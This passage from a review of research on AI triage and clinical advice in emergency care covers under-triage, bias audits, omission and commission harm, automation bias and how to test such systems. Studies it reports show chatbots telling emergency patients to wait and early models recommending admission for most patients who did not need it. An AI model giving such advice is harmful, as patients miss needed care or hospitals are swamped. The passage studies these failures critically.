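Ashour and El-Banna call the modeling behind these projections exploratory, and no hospital has observed the projected results. They also found that many of the studies did not report whether predicted risks matched actual rates, or test the model at a hospital other than the one that supplied its training data. The four pooled studies gave quite different results, and the AUC at a new hospital could reasonably be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. In four studies that compared an AI model with ordinary triage on the same patients, the model's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120. This is fairly good evidence that the models rank patients better than ordinary triage does, but weak evidence that using them would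 improve patients' outcomes.

An AUC also doesn't measure whether nurses accept or ignore a tool's suggestions. A hospital can measure the combined effect of the tool and the nurses by comparing visits before and after it introduces the tool, as Taylor and colleagues did in their study of AI support for triage. But anything else that changed between the two periods, such as staffing or the number of patients, can then look like an effect of the tool. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Taylor, has since evaluated the economics of one such tool, TriageGO, at several American sites. Three of the eight authors list the diagnostics company Danaher as an affiliation, so hospitals should also look for results from independent groups.

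### ChatGPT Health's advice to patients

Many people now ask a chatbot how urgent their symptoms are before a nurse sees them. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai soon published a test of it in *Nature Medicine*. DHInsights (2026) reported that the chatbot rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and sent roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor.

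Clinicians wrote the cases as messages from patients. Each came in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs or blood results. The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message contained a remark that might sway the answer, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which made 16 variants of each version. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

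- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

It also had to explain its choice and state its confidence, and it could not ask questions.

ChatGPT Health sometimes recognized the illness but misjudged its urgency. In one case described by DHInsights, a patient had signs of early respiratory failure, and the chatbot described the danger in its explanation but advised the patient to wait. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot got textbook emergencies right but had trouble judging how much time a patient had.

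The chatbot's suicide-risk alerts were also unreliable. Nadkarni said in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* that the alerts appeared more consistently in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they intended to hurt themselves.

An OpenAI spokesperson told OPB that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT. The company also told Gizmodo that the product was a work in progress and that the study had tested immediate triage decisions. OpenAI has an interest in defending its product, but independent researchers have since found a good deal of support for its reply.

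In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that the 52% came from only two illnesses: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each illness had two versions, each with 16 variants, for a total of 64 answers. ChatGPT Health chose too low a level of urgency in 33 of them, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma.

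The researchers then gave 60 of the original cases, without the 16 variations, to six general-purpose models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tried the original wording and also rewrote each case as a patient might put it, with the same facts. Sometimes the model had to answer with a letter. At other times it answered freely, and two LLMs translated its main recommendation into a letter. The table shows how often the six models, with two attempts each, sent the emergency patients to hospital immediately:

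| | Original wording, letter | Patient's wording, letter | Patient's wording, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12, depending on the grader |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Under-triage | 17% | 21% | 50% |

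The same models under-triaged the same four patients 17% or 50% of the time, depending on how they were allowed to answer. Graders scored every under-triaged free-text answer as a C, "within 24 to 48 hours", although the models typically told these patients to be seen that day. The four-letter scale has no level for "today", so the graders had to choose between C and "now".

Models sometimes score better when they can answer freely. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the letter for emergency care in none of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2's count rose from 4 to 25. Testing in a single format can evidently make a model look much better or much worse than it is.

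The advice was also conditional in 60% of the free answers across all 60 cases. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. A triage nurse on the telephone might give similar advice and then wait for the reading. The models asked the patient a question in 37% of the free answers, but the test stopped before the patient could reply.

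A physician who checked a sample of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately. The patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses of an inhaler. This is one doctor's view against that of the panel that wrote the original answers, but 28 of the 33 errors depend on who is right.

The format does not explain every error, however. When the asthma message included measurements, ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of the 16 variants, including the basic one. The six other models saw only the basic variant, in the same format, and chose D every time. This looks like a real weakness in the product as it was in January. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results do not weaken the finding about suicide alerts either.

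The 52% is the error rate on two borderline illnesses, in a format where the model could not ask questions, so it should not be read as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss. On all 60 cases in the original format, the six models in the replication were correct about 82% of the time, close to ChatGPT Health's 80%. GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose to 90% in a single run when it was told to consider how serious a condition is separately from how soon it needs care. This suggests that part of the problem is easy to fix.

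### When people use the chatbot themselves

A conditional answer is safe only if the person understands it and acts on it. To test whether people do both, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*).

Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose a level of care on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led them to that choice. Chance decided whether they could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or were in a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers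 also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the patient:

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

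On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because a model earned credit for naming any condition on a list but had to choose the one correct level of care out of five. But the scoring cannot explain why Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions and the worst at judging urgency, so diagnostic accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing a triage assistant among them.

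People who used the models did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming conditions. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only some of the important facts. Even when the replies included a relevant condition, many participants did not pick it. The replies included an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct.

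Small differences in wording could also greatly change the chatbot's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

None of the participants was ill, and each earned £2.25, so they may have taken less care than a frightened patient would. That could have lowered all the scores, but it can hardly explain why the chatbots gave no advantage, because the control group was also healthy and paid the same. A better objection is that the models are old. OpenAI told OPB that the version of ChatGPT in the study had since been corrected to address some of the study's concerns. Newer models ask more questions, and the SymptomAI results suggest that systematic questions help. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks,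 but doubt that this would necessarily help real users.

Their results support that doubt. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly. Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real people would do, because they did better and often found different scenarios easy. This is a reason to be cautious about MIRA and other agents whose patients are played by an LLM.

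In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji draws on this study and the ChatGPT Health test to argue that clinicians are currently better than AI at real-world triage. That is quite likely true when a worried person is using AI alone at home, though neither study had a nurse or doctor triage the same patients.

### Who gets the wrong level?

The error rate for some patients can be much higher than the overall rate. In the Californian study, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients to be under-triaged, after the researchers adjusted for age, vital signs, other illnesses and the hospital. They were also slightly more likely to be over-triaged. A system trained to match those nurses' decisions would probably learn the same pattern.

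Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas used patient outcomes to test LLMs for bias (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). They took real records from two American hospitals and paired patients who had seemed equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. The models had to choose who should be seen first. Given neutral clinical information, they did well above chance at picking the patient who later got worse. The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary and asked again, making 221,556 comparisons in all.

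Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department changed the model's choice from right to wrong in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and it made some choices worse with every model and at both hospitals. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies had the same effect in up to 9.5% of comparisons. Adding race, language or insurance status did not consistently make choices worse.

The researchers compared two ways of describing a patient as a frequent visitor. A stigmatizing description hurt the models' performance more than a neutral one, such as "an established patient with multiple chronic conditions", in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This difference is hard to defend, because tone is not evidence of how sick a patient is. Using the visit history itself is easier to defend, since frequent visitors may be at lower risk on average. The test would make any use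 of that history look like a mistake, because the researchers added it to the patient who was about to get worse.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues used a model to look for bias in human decisions. They trained Mistral NeMo 12B to predict the urgency levels that nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital had assigned, using part of a set of more than 140,000 visits. The model agreed with the nurses about as well as nurses usually agree with each other. They then had another LLM rewrite each of the remaining records, changing only the patient's sex. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male one to get a less urgent level. When they repeated the method on American records, the gap was 2.2 points. It disappeared when they trained the model on records with no mention of sex.

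The researchers say that a gap this small, about a hundredth of a level on average in Bordeaux, is unlikely to matter to any one patient and does not prove that nurses treat women differently. It may be more worrying that, in the American records, changing the patient's sex changed the predicted level in 28% of pairs. The average gap is small because most of those changes cancelled out, but a patient whose level depends on one irrelevant word is badly served whether that word raises or lowers it.

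The Californian data seem to contradict this result, because women there were 19% less likely than men to be under-triaged after adjustment, but the two studies measure different things. Sax and colleagues counted a patient as under-triaged only if critical treatment or other care followed. If doctors also treat women less aggressively for the same illness, some women whom nurses rated too low would not be counted. The Bordeaux method avoids that problem by comparing identical records, but it can detect only bias that remains in the written notes.

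Bias in one model or task is a poor predictor of bias in another. In the simulated headache consultations, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice to women about three times as often as to men, a far larger gap than in either audit of triage records. Jarrett told Alexander that because bias varies by model, hospitals should test each tool against real patients' outcomes before using it.

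## What harm can AI advice on tests, treatment and admission do?

Suppose two systems both correctly diagnose pneumonia in a man who is struggling to breathe. One fails to recommend the antibiotics he needs, which is harm by omission. The other recommends penicillin, although his notes mention a serious allergy to it. Recommending something that hurts the patient is harm by commission, which also includes needless scans, drugs and hospital stays. A diagnostic benchmark gives both systems full marks because both named the right disease.

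### Early models would have admitted most patients

In an early test using real emergency patients' notes, AI models erred mostly by recommending care that patients didn't need. Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, gave two OpenAI models the history and examination findings from emergency physicians' notes in San Francisco. The models had three tasks, which were to judge whether each patient needed admission, whether they needed a scan (including an X-ray) and whether they needed antibiotics. A resident physician answered the same questions for 1,000 visits that matched the department's usual mix of patients.

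The researchers compared every answer with what the hospital had done. In the table, "extra" means that the adviser said yes and the hospital had not done it, and "missed" means the reverse:

| Decision | Patients who had it | Resident physician | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 238 | 79 extra, 87 missed | 714 extra, 1 missed | 568 extra, 1 missed |
| Scan | 630 | 109 extra, 103 missed | 314 extra, 11 missed | 188 extra, 68 missed |
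| Antibiotics | 172 | 142 extra, 76 missed | 642 extra, 10 missed | 117 extra, 66 missed |

GPT-4-turbo recommended admitting 805 of the 1,000 patients. When the researchers told it to suggest admission only if absolutely required, it still recommended admitting 680.

Compared with the resident, GPT-4-turbo missed 86 fewer admissions but advised 489 more extra ones, or about six for each additional admission it caught. Six extra blood tests would be worth doing to catch one emergency, but an admission can occupy a bed for days, and no hospital could triple its admissions. A "missed" admission is also not necessarily a missed emergency, because doctors admit some patients for reasons that the history and examination don't show, such as a later test result or having no one at home to look after them.

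Antibiotics were an exception because GPT-4-turbo made fewer errors of both kinds than the resident, although GPT-3.5-turbo recommended them for most patients. The resident had two years of training in general medicine, so this does not show that GPT-4-turbo would do better than an emergency specialist. However, an emergency physician who labeled a tenth of the cases was about as accurate as the resident.

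Later systems seem to admit fewer patients unnecessarily. MIRA, the agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system, admitted nine of the 42 patients who could have gone home (21%), while GPT-4-turbo admitted 568 of 762 (75%). MIRA's test covered only two diseases, so its task may have been easier.

Newer models that have to write a whole plan often make the opposite mistake and leave out things the patient needs. The form of the question probably explains part of this, because Williams and colleagues named the action and a cautious model could say yes, while a model that writes its own plan has to come up with the action first.

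### How specialists rated the harm of each option

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced the most detailed test of such plans. It uses 100 cases drawn from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients. There are ten cases from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, neurology and infectious diseases. In 2026 the same team published a larger version that also presents each case in ten altered forms, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

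The researchers asked eight LLMs for good and bad suggestions of what a doctor might do in each case, then merged the 17,278 answers into 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option on a nine-point scale. The rating reflects both whether the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm and how severe the harm of a wrong choice would be. A wrong choice means leaving out an appropriate option, such as a critical blood test, or going ahead with an inappropriate one, such as a dangerous drug. Options with middling ratings count as uncertain and have no harm level.

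The physicians mostly agreed. Their three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the options that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. An error counts as severe only if all three called it severe.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose was due in two weeks and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised the doctor to hold the dose, contact her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction. Both models recognized a severe reaction, so scoring their diagnoses could not have shown which advice was more dangerous.

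The main score is a version of F1, the combination of precision and recall that EarlyDx used, but it weights each action by how much harm is at stake. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a patient needs three actions, and omitting one would do severe harm while omitting either of the others would do mild harm. The weights add up to 26, so a plan that omits one of the minor actions has a recall of 25/26, or 96%, and a plan that omits the vital one has a recall of 2/26, or 8%. Without weights, both plans would have a recall of 67%.

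### What the models left out

In the current version, the researchers tested 20 LLMs and four AI tools built for clinicians, which look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Sivanathan and colleagues quote the first version, which reported potential severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases and classed 76.6% of errors as omissions. The models and the scoring changed between versions, so the higher numbers do not mean that AI has become more dangerous.

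Doing nothing for any patient could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems did. The clinical tools did better than the general-purpose models, and teams of models in which one reviewed another's plan did better still.

The first version also tested the effect of caution by giving some models two different instructions. One asked for no more than five recommendations unless more were necessary, and told the model to avoid harm at all costs. The other asked it to maximize benefit and minimize harm. GPT-5, which by default rarely suggested anything of doubtful value, became safer when it made recommendations more freely, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already suggested a lot, became less safe when it did the same. Across 176 models and teams of models, the safest were between the most sparing and the most generous with their advice.

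*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores omission and commission harm separately, also found higher average scores for omission harm in all six models it tested. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, 0.79, but it was also the grader, so another judge needs to confirm its lead.

These results do not show that omission would also be the main danger in an emergency department. The NOHARM cases are puzzling but mostly not urgent, and a specialist answering a written question tends to recommend many actions, any of which a model can leave out. In some of the tests, the models also had to answer in about 200 words. More importantly, the researchers told the raters to consider only medical harm to the patient. An unnecessary scan therefore counts as harmful for its radiation and side effects, but not for delaying another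 patient's scan.

### Telling a model which error is worse

A crowded city hospital and a clinic two hours from the nearest scanner may reasonably want different amounts of caution. The simplest way to adjust an LLM would be to tell it how much worse one kind of error is than the other. In September, Liu and colleagues tested whether that works. They gave data on 768 women to four open-weight models (two versions each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low.

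The instructions gave the relative severity of the two errors. By the threshold formula, a woman with a 10% risk should move from "low" to "high" when a missed case goes from being rated twice as bad as a false alarm to 20 times as bad. Rating false alarms as worse should have the opposite effect.

The researchers tried three wordings of the instruction with each model. The answers shifted the right way for both kinds of error in only two of the 12 combinations. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the researchers rephrased the instruction. Under one rewording, the larger Qwen model became less likely to answer "high" as the stated harm of a missed diagnosis rose.

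From the models' internal activity, the researchers could work out each woman's risk about as accurately as standard statistical methods predict it. They could also tell which error the instructions had described as worse. The models therefore had both pieces of information but mostly failed to combine them. When the instructions did not say which error was worse, all four models gave cautious answers. They flagged 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes, but also 51% to 72% of those who did not.

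Assessing diabetes risk is not an emergency decision. These models are also old and answered without reasoning first, so newer ones may do better. A hospital could easily repeat the test on its own system by changing the stated costs, rewording the instructions and checking whether the advice moves in the right direction.

### Does a clinician catch bad advice?

Most plans for using AI in hospitals leave the decision to a doctor, who is supposed to reject bad advice. People often accept it instead, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

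| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The percentages should not be applied to emergency care, because this was an experiment with images and the advice was wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate. But Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians also frequently missed errors in an LLM's output, and their diagnoses became less accurate.

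The best evidence from real consultations comes from primary care in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied 16 urban clinics where staff could press a button to get GPT-4o's comments on their notes. The clinics offer urgent care around the clock but are not emergency departments, and only 1% of the patients were 60 or older. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after a three-year diploma. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024:

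| What the reviewers found | Consultations |
|---|---|
| A safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 (37%) |
| Harmful advice from GPT-4o | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful advice that the clinician fully or partly adopted | 67 (4.6%) |
| A risk in the first notes that the advice removed or reduced | 118 (8.0%) |
| A risky plan that the clinician kept despite helpful advice | 362 (25%) |

Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part. The most common problem was recommending an unsuitable drug, followed by failing to mention an important possible diagnosis. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

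Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, and they conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice. That comparison may be misleading because the researchers' review of the 37 most serious cases found that most involved GPT-4o failing to correct a mistake already in the notes. A clinician who changed nothing after such a reply would seem to have followed harmful advice, while changing nothing after good advice meant ignoring it. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of consultations, so habit, rather than a preference for bad advice, could explain much of the difference.

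The 37 cases also depend on opinion, since one reviewer contributed ten of them and the researchers considered many to be judgment calls. Still, a clinician who doesn't correct a mistake because the AI didn't flag it gains nothing from the second opinion and may become more confident in the mistake.

### Errors that advice can prevent

The Kenyan clinicians' own notes raised safety concerns almost five times as often as GPT-4o gave harmful advice. The tool reduced a risk in 118 consultations, and clinicians adopted harmful advice in 67. In one consultation, a clinician had seen a child with a cough and abdominal pain. After GPT-4o flagged the child's long-standing soiling as a possible sign of constipation, the clinician examined the child again and started treatment. These counts favor the tool, but they do not account for how serious each case was, and there was no comparison group.

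*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial by the same clinic network. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI assistant that commented automatically as they wrote. Reviewers judged the assisted officers' diagnoses and treatment plans to be better. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the estimate slightly favored the AI, with a margin of error from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

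Six patients in the trial died and 27 needed a hospital stay. Independent reviewers linked none of these events to the AI. But the trial, with 9,691 patients, was too small to rule out rare serious harms, which emergency departments worry about most.

The trial also showed that clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. The assistant gave a red alert when it flagged something in the notes as wrong or dangerous. Reviewers checked 1,000 of these alerts and rated the assistant's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases.

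*First, do NOHARM* includes a randomized experiment in which 101 American physicians, 21 of whom practiced emergency medicine, each wrote plans for six of the benchmark's cases. They could use ordinary references for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for two and anything they liked for the other two. Using AI improved their plans, but they often left out valuable suggestions it had made and still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's alone. Physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and the number of messages had no clear relation to the quality of the plan.

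These experiments suggest that AI advice could prevent many errors if doctors used it better. They are weaker evidence about emergency physicians, because the American cases were outpatient questions and the doctors had no other patients waiting. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases* describes another experiment, in which emergency medicine residents and medical students in Philadelphia ordered scans online with help from an LLM, but their patients were also simulated.

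### When caution delays other patients

Making systems recommend more could reduce severe errors if most of them are omissions, but in an emergency department some of the resulting harm falls on other patients. Sivanathan and colleagues warn of crowded departments, chains of further tests and staff who stop paying attention to alarms.

Waiting times can rise much faster than the number of tests. Suppose a CT scanner can handle an average of four patients an hour and three arrive. If arrivals and scan times vary randomly, a standard queuing formula gives the average wait:

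wait = arrivals per hour / (capacity × (capacity − arrivals per hour))

This gives a wait of 3 / (4 × 1) hours, or 45 minutes. If an AI system's advice leads doctors to order 20% more scans, 3.6 patients arrive each hour and the wait triples to 3.6 / (4 × 0.4) hours, or 2 hours 15 minutes. The same increase would add little to the wait for a scanner that is idle half the time, so the harm depends heavily on how busy the department already is.

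Staff scan patients who seem urgent first, such as those with obvious signs of a stroke, so the extra delay falls mostly on people who seem less urgent. Some of these people are also in danger. In the Californian triage study, nurses gave a third of critically ill patients a middle or low urgency level.

Poor advice can also make staff ignore good advice. Some of the Kenyan clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when its suggestions did not fit their clinics, such as when it recommended tests they did not have. It also treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude. An emergency physician who has dismissed many needless warnings about lung clots may dismiss a correct one without reading it.

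It is uncertain whether AI advice would increase the number of scans. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, which is a different technology from an LLM. Emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on the subtle cases when they used it, and the software redirected chest CT use without reducing it. The paper also cites two studies of other decision-support tools. In one, at five centers, CT use fell by 6% to 10% among physicians who ordered many scans and rose slightly among those who ordered few. The other, a randomized trial in Calgary, found no significant effect on scanning.

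## How should an AI system be tested for emergency care?

A stored record cannot show whether AI advice would lead doctors to order more scans or miss fewer lung clots, because the doctors in the record never saw the advice. Most studies of AI for emergency care still rely on stored records or invented patients. Srirag and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and found one with data collected alongside live care and none that reported a system in clinical use in an emergency department. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of LLMs across medicine that found only 19 randomized trials with real-world data.

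### Simulated patients who leave things out

Cheaper tests are still useful before any trial if they resemble the work the system would do. For a system that would triage patients without a clinician, Sivanathan and colleagues require testers to withhold information on purpose, penalize both under-triage and over-triage, and check their simulated patients against real ones.

To show why withholding information matters, Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who tells an online triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, which suggests a subarachnoid hemorrhage. In a test, the evaluator would know her diagnosis and the right advice, but the system would learn how the pain began only by asking. The evaluator would then vary what the patients leave out. Some patients should also play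 down their symptoms or get facts wrong. In one study that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, models accepted invented clinical details and built on them in 50% to 82% of cases.

The score would penalize under-triage of must-not-miss conditions and needless escalation, and give credit for recognizing when there is too little information. It would depend on the system's advice, not the reasons it gives. ChatGPT Health would have failed such a test when it described the signs of respiratory failure but told the patient to wait. A tester could also pair the woman with a patient who sends the same first message but has a migraine. If the system sends both to hospital whatever they answer, its questions have no effect on its advice.

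Sivanathan and colleagues want three kinds of evidence that the simulated patients are realistic:

- Clinicians cannot tell the simulated conversations from real ones.
- Rare dangerous conditions are as common and as varied as in real life.
- Systems that do well with the simulated patients also do well with real ones.

The last is the most important and the hardest to obtain, because someone must first test several systems on real patients and follow them up. Testers should not skip it, because Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones. Matching the real frequency of each disease also requires many simulated patients. If one headache patient in 100 has a hemorrhage, a test with 300 hemorrhages needs 30,000 simulated patients. Testers could use fewer by including a higher proportion of hemorrhages and adjusting the results afterwards.

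Eight of the 13 authors list the company Atman Labs as an affiliation, though they declare no conflict of interest. They have proposed these tests but have not yet run them. They also do not specify how much worse a miss is than a needless escalation, which any score combining the two errors must take into account.

### Thirteen scores for a triage tool

A framework from November, SAFE-Triage, scores much more than urgency. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, designed it for tools that talk directly to patients. Human raters give each tool 1 to 6 points on 13 dimensions:

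| Area | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Clinical performance | Correct diagnosis; appropriate triage recommendation; enough relevant questions |
| Conversation with the patient | Clarity; fluency; coherence; relevance; suitable medical terms; user trust |
| Summary for the clinician | Completeness; use of a standard format; clinical prudence; brevity |

The framework adds automatic measures of the text, scores from an LLM acting as a judge, and simulations of rare and dangerous diseases.

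Heerschap and colleagues tested two tools. One used GPT-5.2 for the whole task. The other used a statistical model to set the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level and an LLM to write the text around a fixed series of yes-or-no questions. Two critical care doctors rated the GPT-5.2 tool higher on all 13 dimensions, but they knew which tool they were rating. Both tools scored lowest on asking enough questions.

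The results for diagnosis and urgency differed again in the simulations. These included 12 patients with a stroke, a lung clot or a heart attack, and the researchers ran each case 20 times. GPT-5.2 named the dangerous condition as its main diagnosis in 165 of 240 runs, and the statistical tool did so in 108. But GPT-5.2's usual triage level was too low for three of the 12 patients, and the statistical tool's was too low for only one. Twelve patients are too few to say which tool is safer. On 10,030 real records, GPT-5.2 chose too low a level less often than the statistical tool, for 13.1% of patients compared with 29.8%.

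The extra scores can be useful, because a patient who doesn't understand or trust good advice may ignore it. But they shouldn't be averaged with the clinical scores, because a clinically weak tool could then outrank a stronger one. A tool that scored 2 on each clinical dimension and 6 on everything else would average 5.1, while one that scored 6 on each clinical dimension and 4.5 on everything else would average 4.8. A hospital should first set a minimum for clinical performance, then compare the other scores only among tools that reach it.

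The automatic measures were poor substitutes for clinicians' ratings. The statistical tool's text scored as easier to read on a standard readability formula, but the doctors found GPT-5.2's text clearer. The LLM judge's scores were only weakly related to the doctors' scores.

Heerschap and colleagues' simulated patients would not meet Sivanathan and colleagues' requirements. When the statistical tool asked about a symptom that the notes did not mention, the simulated patient answered "no". GPT-5.2's patient could say that it did not know, but did so in only 0.8% of its replies. All 10,030 patients in the records were admitted to the hospital, and only 43 had an ESI level of 4 or 5. The results therefore don't show whether either tool can recognize a patient who could safely stay at home.

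### Net benefit

Net benefit is a standard way to combine misses and false alarms in one number:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p / (1 − p)) / number of patients

Here p is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which acting is worthwhile. As in Pauker and Kassirer's model, choosing p also sets how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For example, a threshold of 5% implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating unnecessarily, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

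Take the two invented systems from earlier, which each assessed 1,000 chest-pain patients, 50 of them with a dangerous condition. System A, the more accurate one, flagged 30 of the 50 and raised 50 false alarms. System B flagged 48 and raised 250. With a threshold of 5%, B's net benefit is

(48 − 250 × 0.05 / 0.95) / 1,000 = 0.0348

That is worth as much as finding 34.8 dangerous conditions per 1,000 patients with no false alarms at all. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients at three thresholds:

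| Threshold p | How many false alarms one miss is worth | System A | System B | Work up everyone | Work up nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 29.0 | 42.9 | 30.6 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 27.4 | 34.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 17.5 | −14.5 | −187.5 | 0 |

B is better at thresholds of 2% and 5%, A is better at 20%, and they are equal at about 8%. A system is useful only if it beats both of the simple policies in the last two columns, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* points out. At 2%, A does slightly worse than working up everyone, although it is more accurate than B, and at 20% a hospital would do better without B.

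The threshold should be chosen by people who bear the consequences of both misses and needless work-ups. Emergency physicians and patients know most about the harm each error does, and hospital managers know how long the queue for the scanner is. A professional body could propose a range, as ACEP did for missed cardiac events. The company that sells the system should not choose p, because A's maker would prefer 20% and B's would prefer 2%. Whoever chooses p should publish it before seeing any results.

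Tests and hospital admissions have different thresholds, so a system that recommends both needs a separate calculation for each. Because reasonable people also disagree about where to set a threshold, researchers usually plot net benefit across a range of thresholds in a graph called a decision curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compared 32 measures and listed a measure of this kind among the four essentials. The others are the AUC, a plot of predicted against actual risk, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the disease.

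Net benefit counts a missed torn aorta and a missed small lung clot as equally bad unless the researchers score them separately. It also assumes that staff act on every alarm, but in practice they act on only some.

### How many patients are enough?

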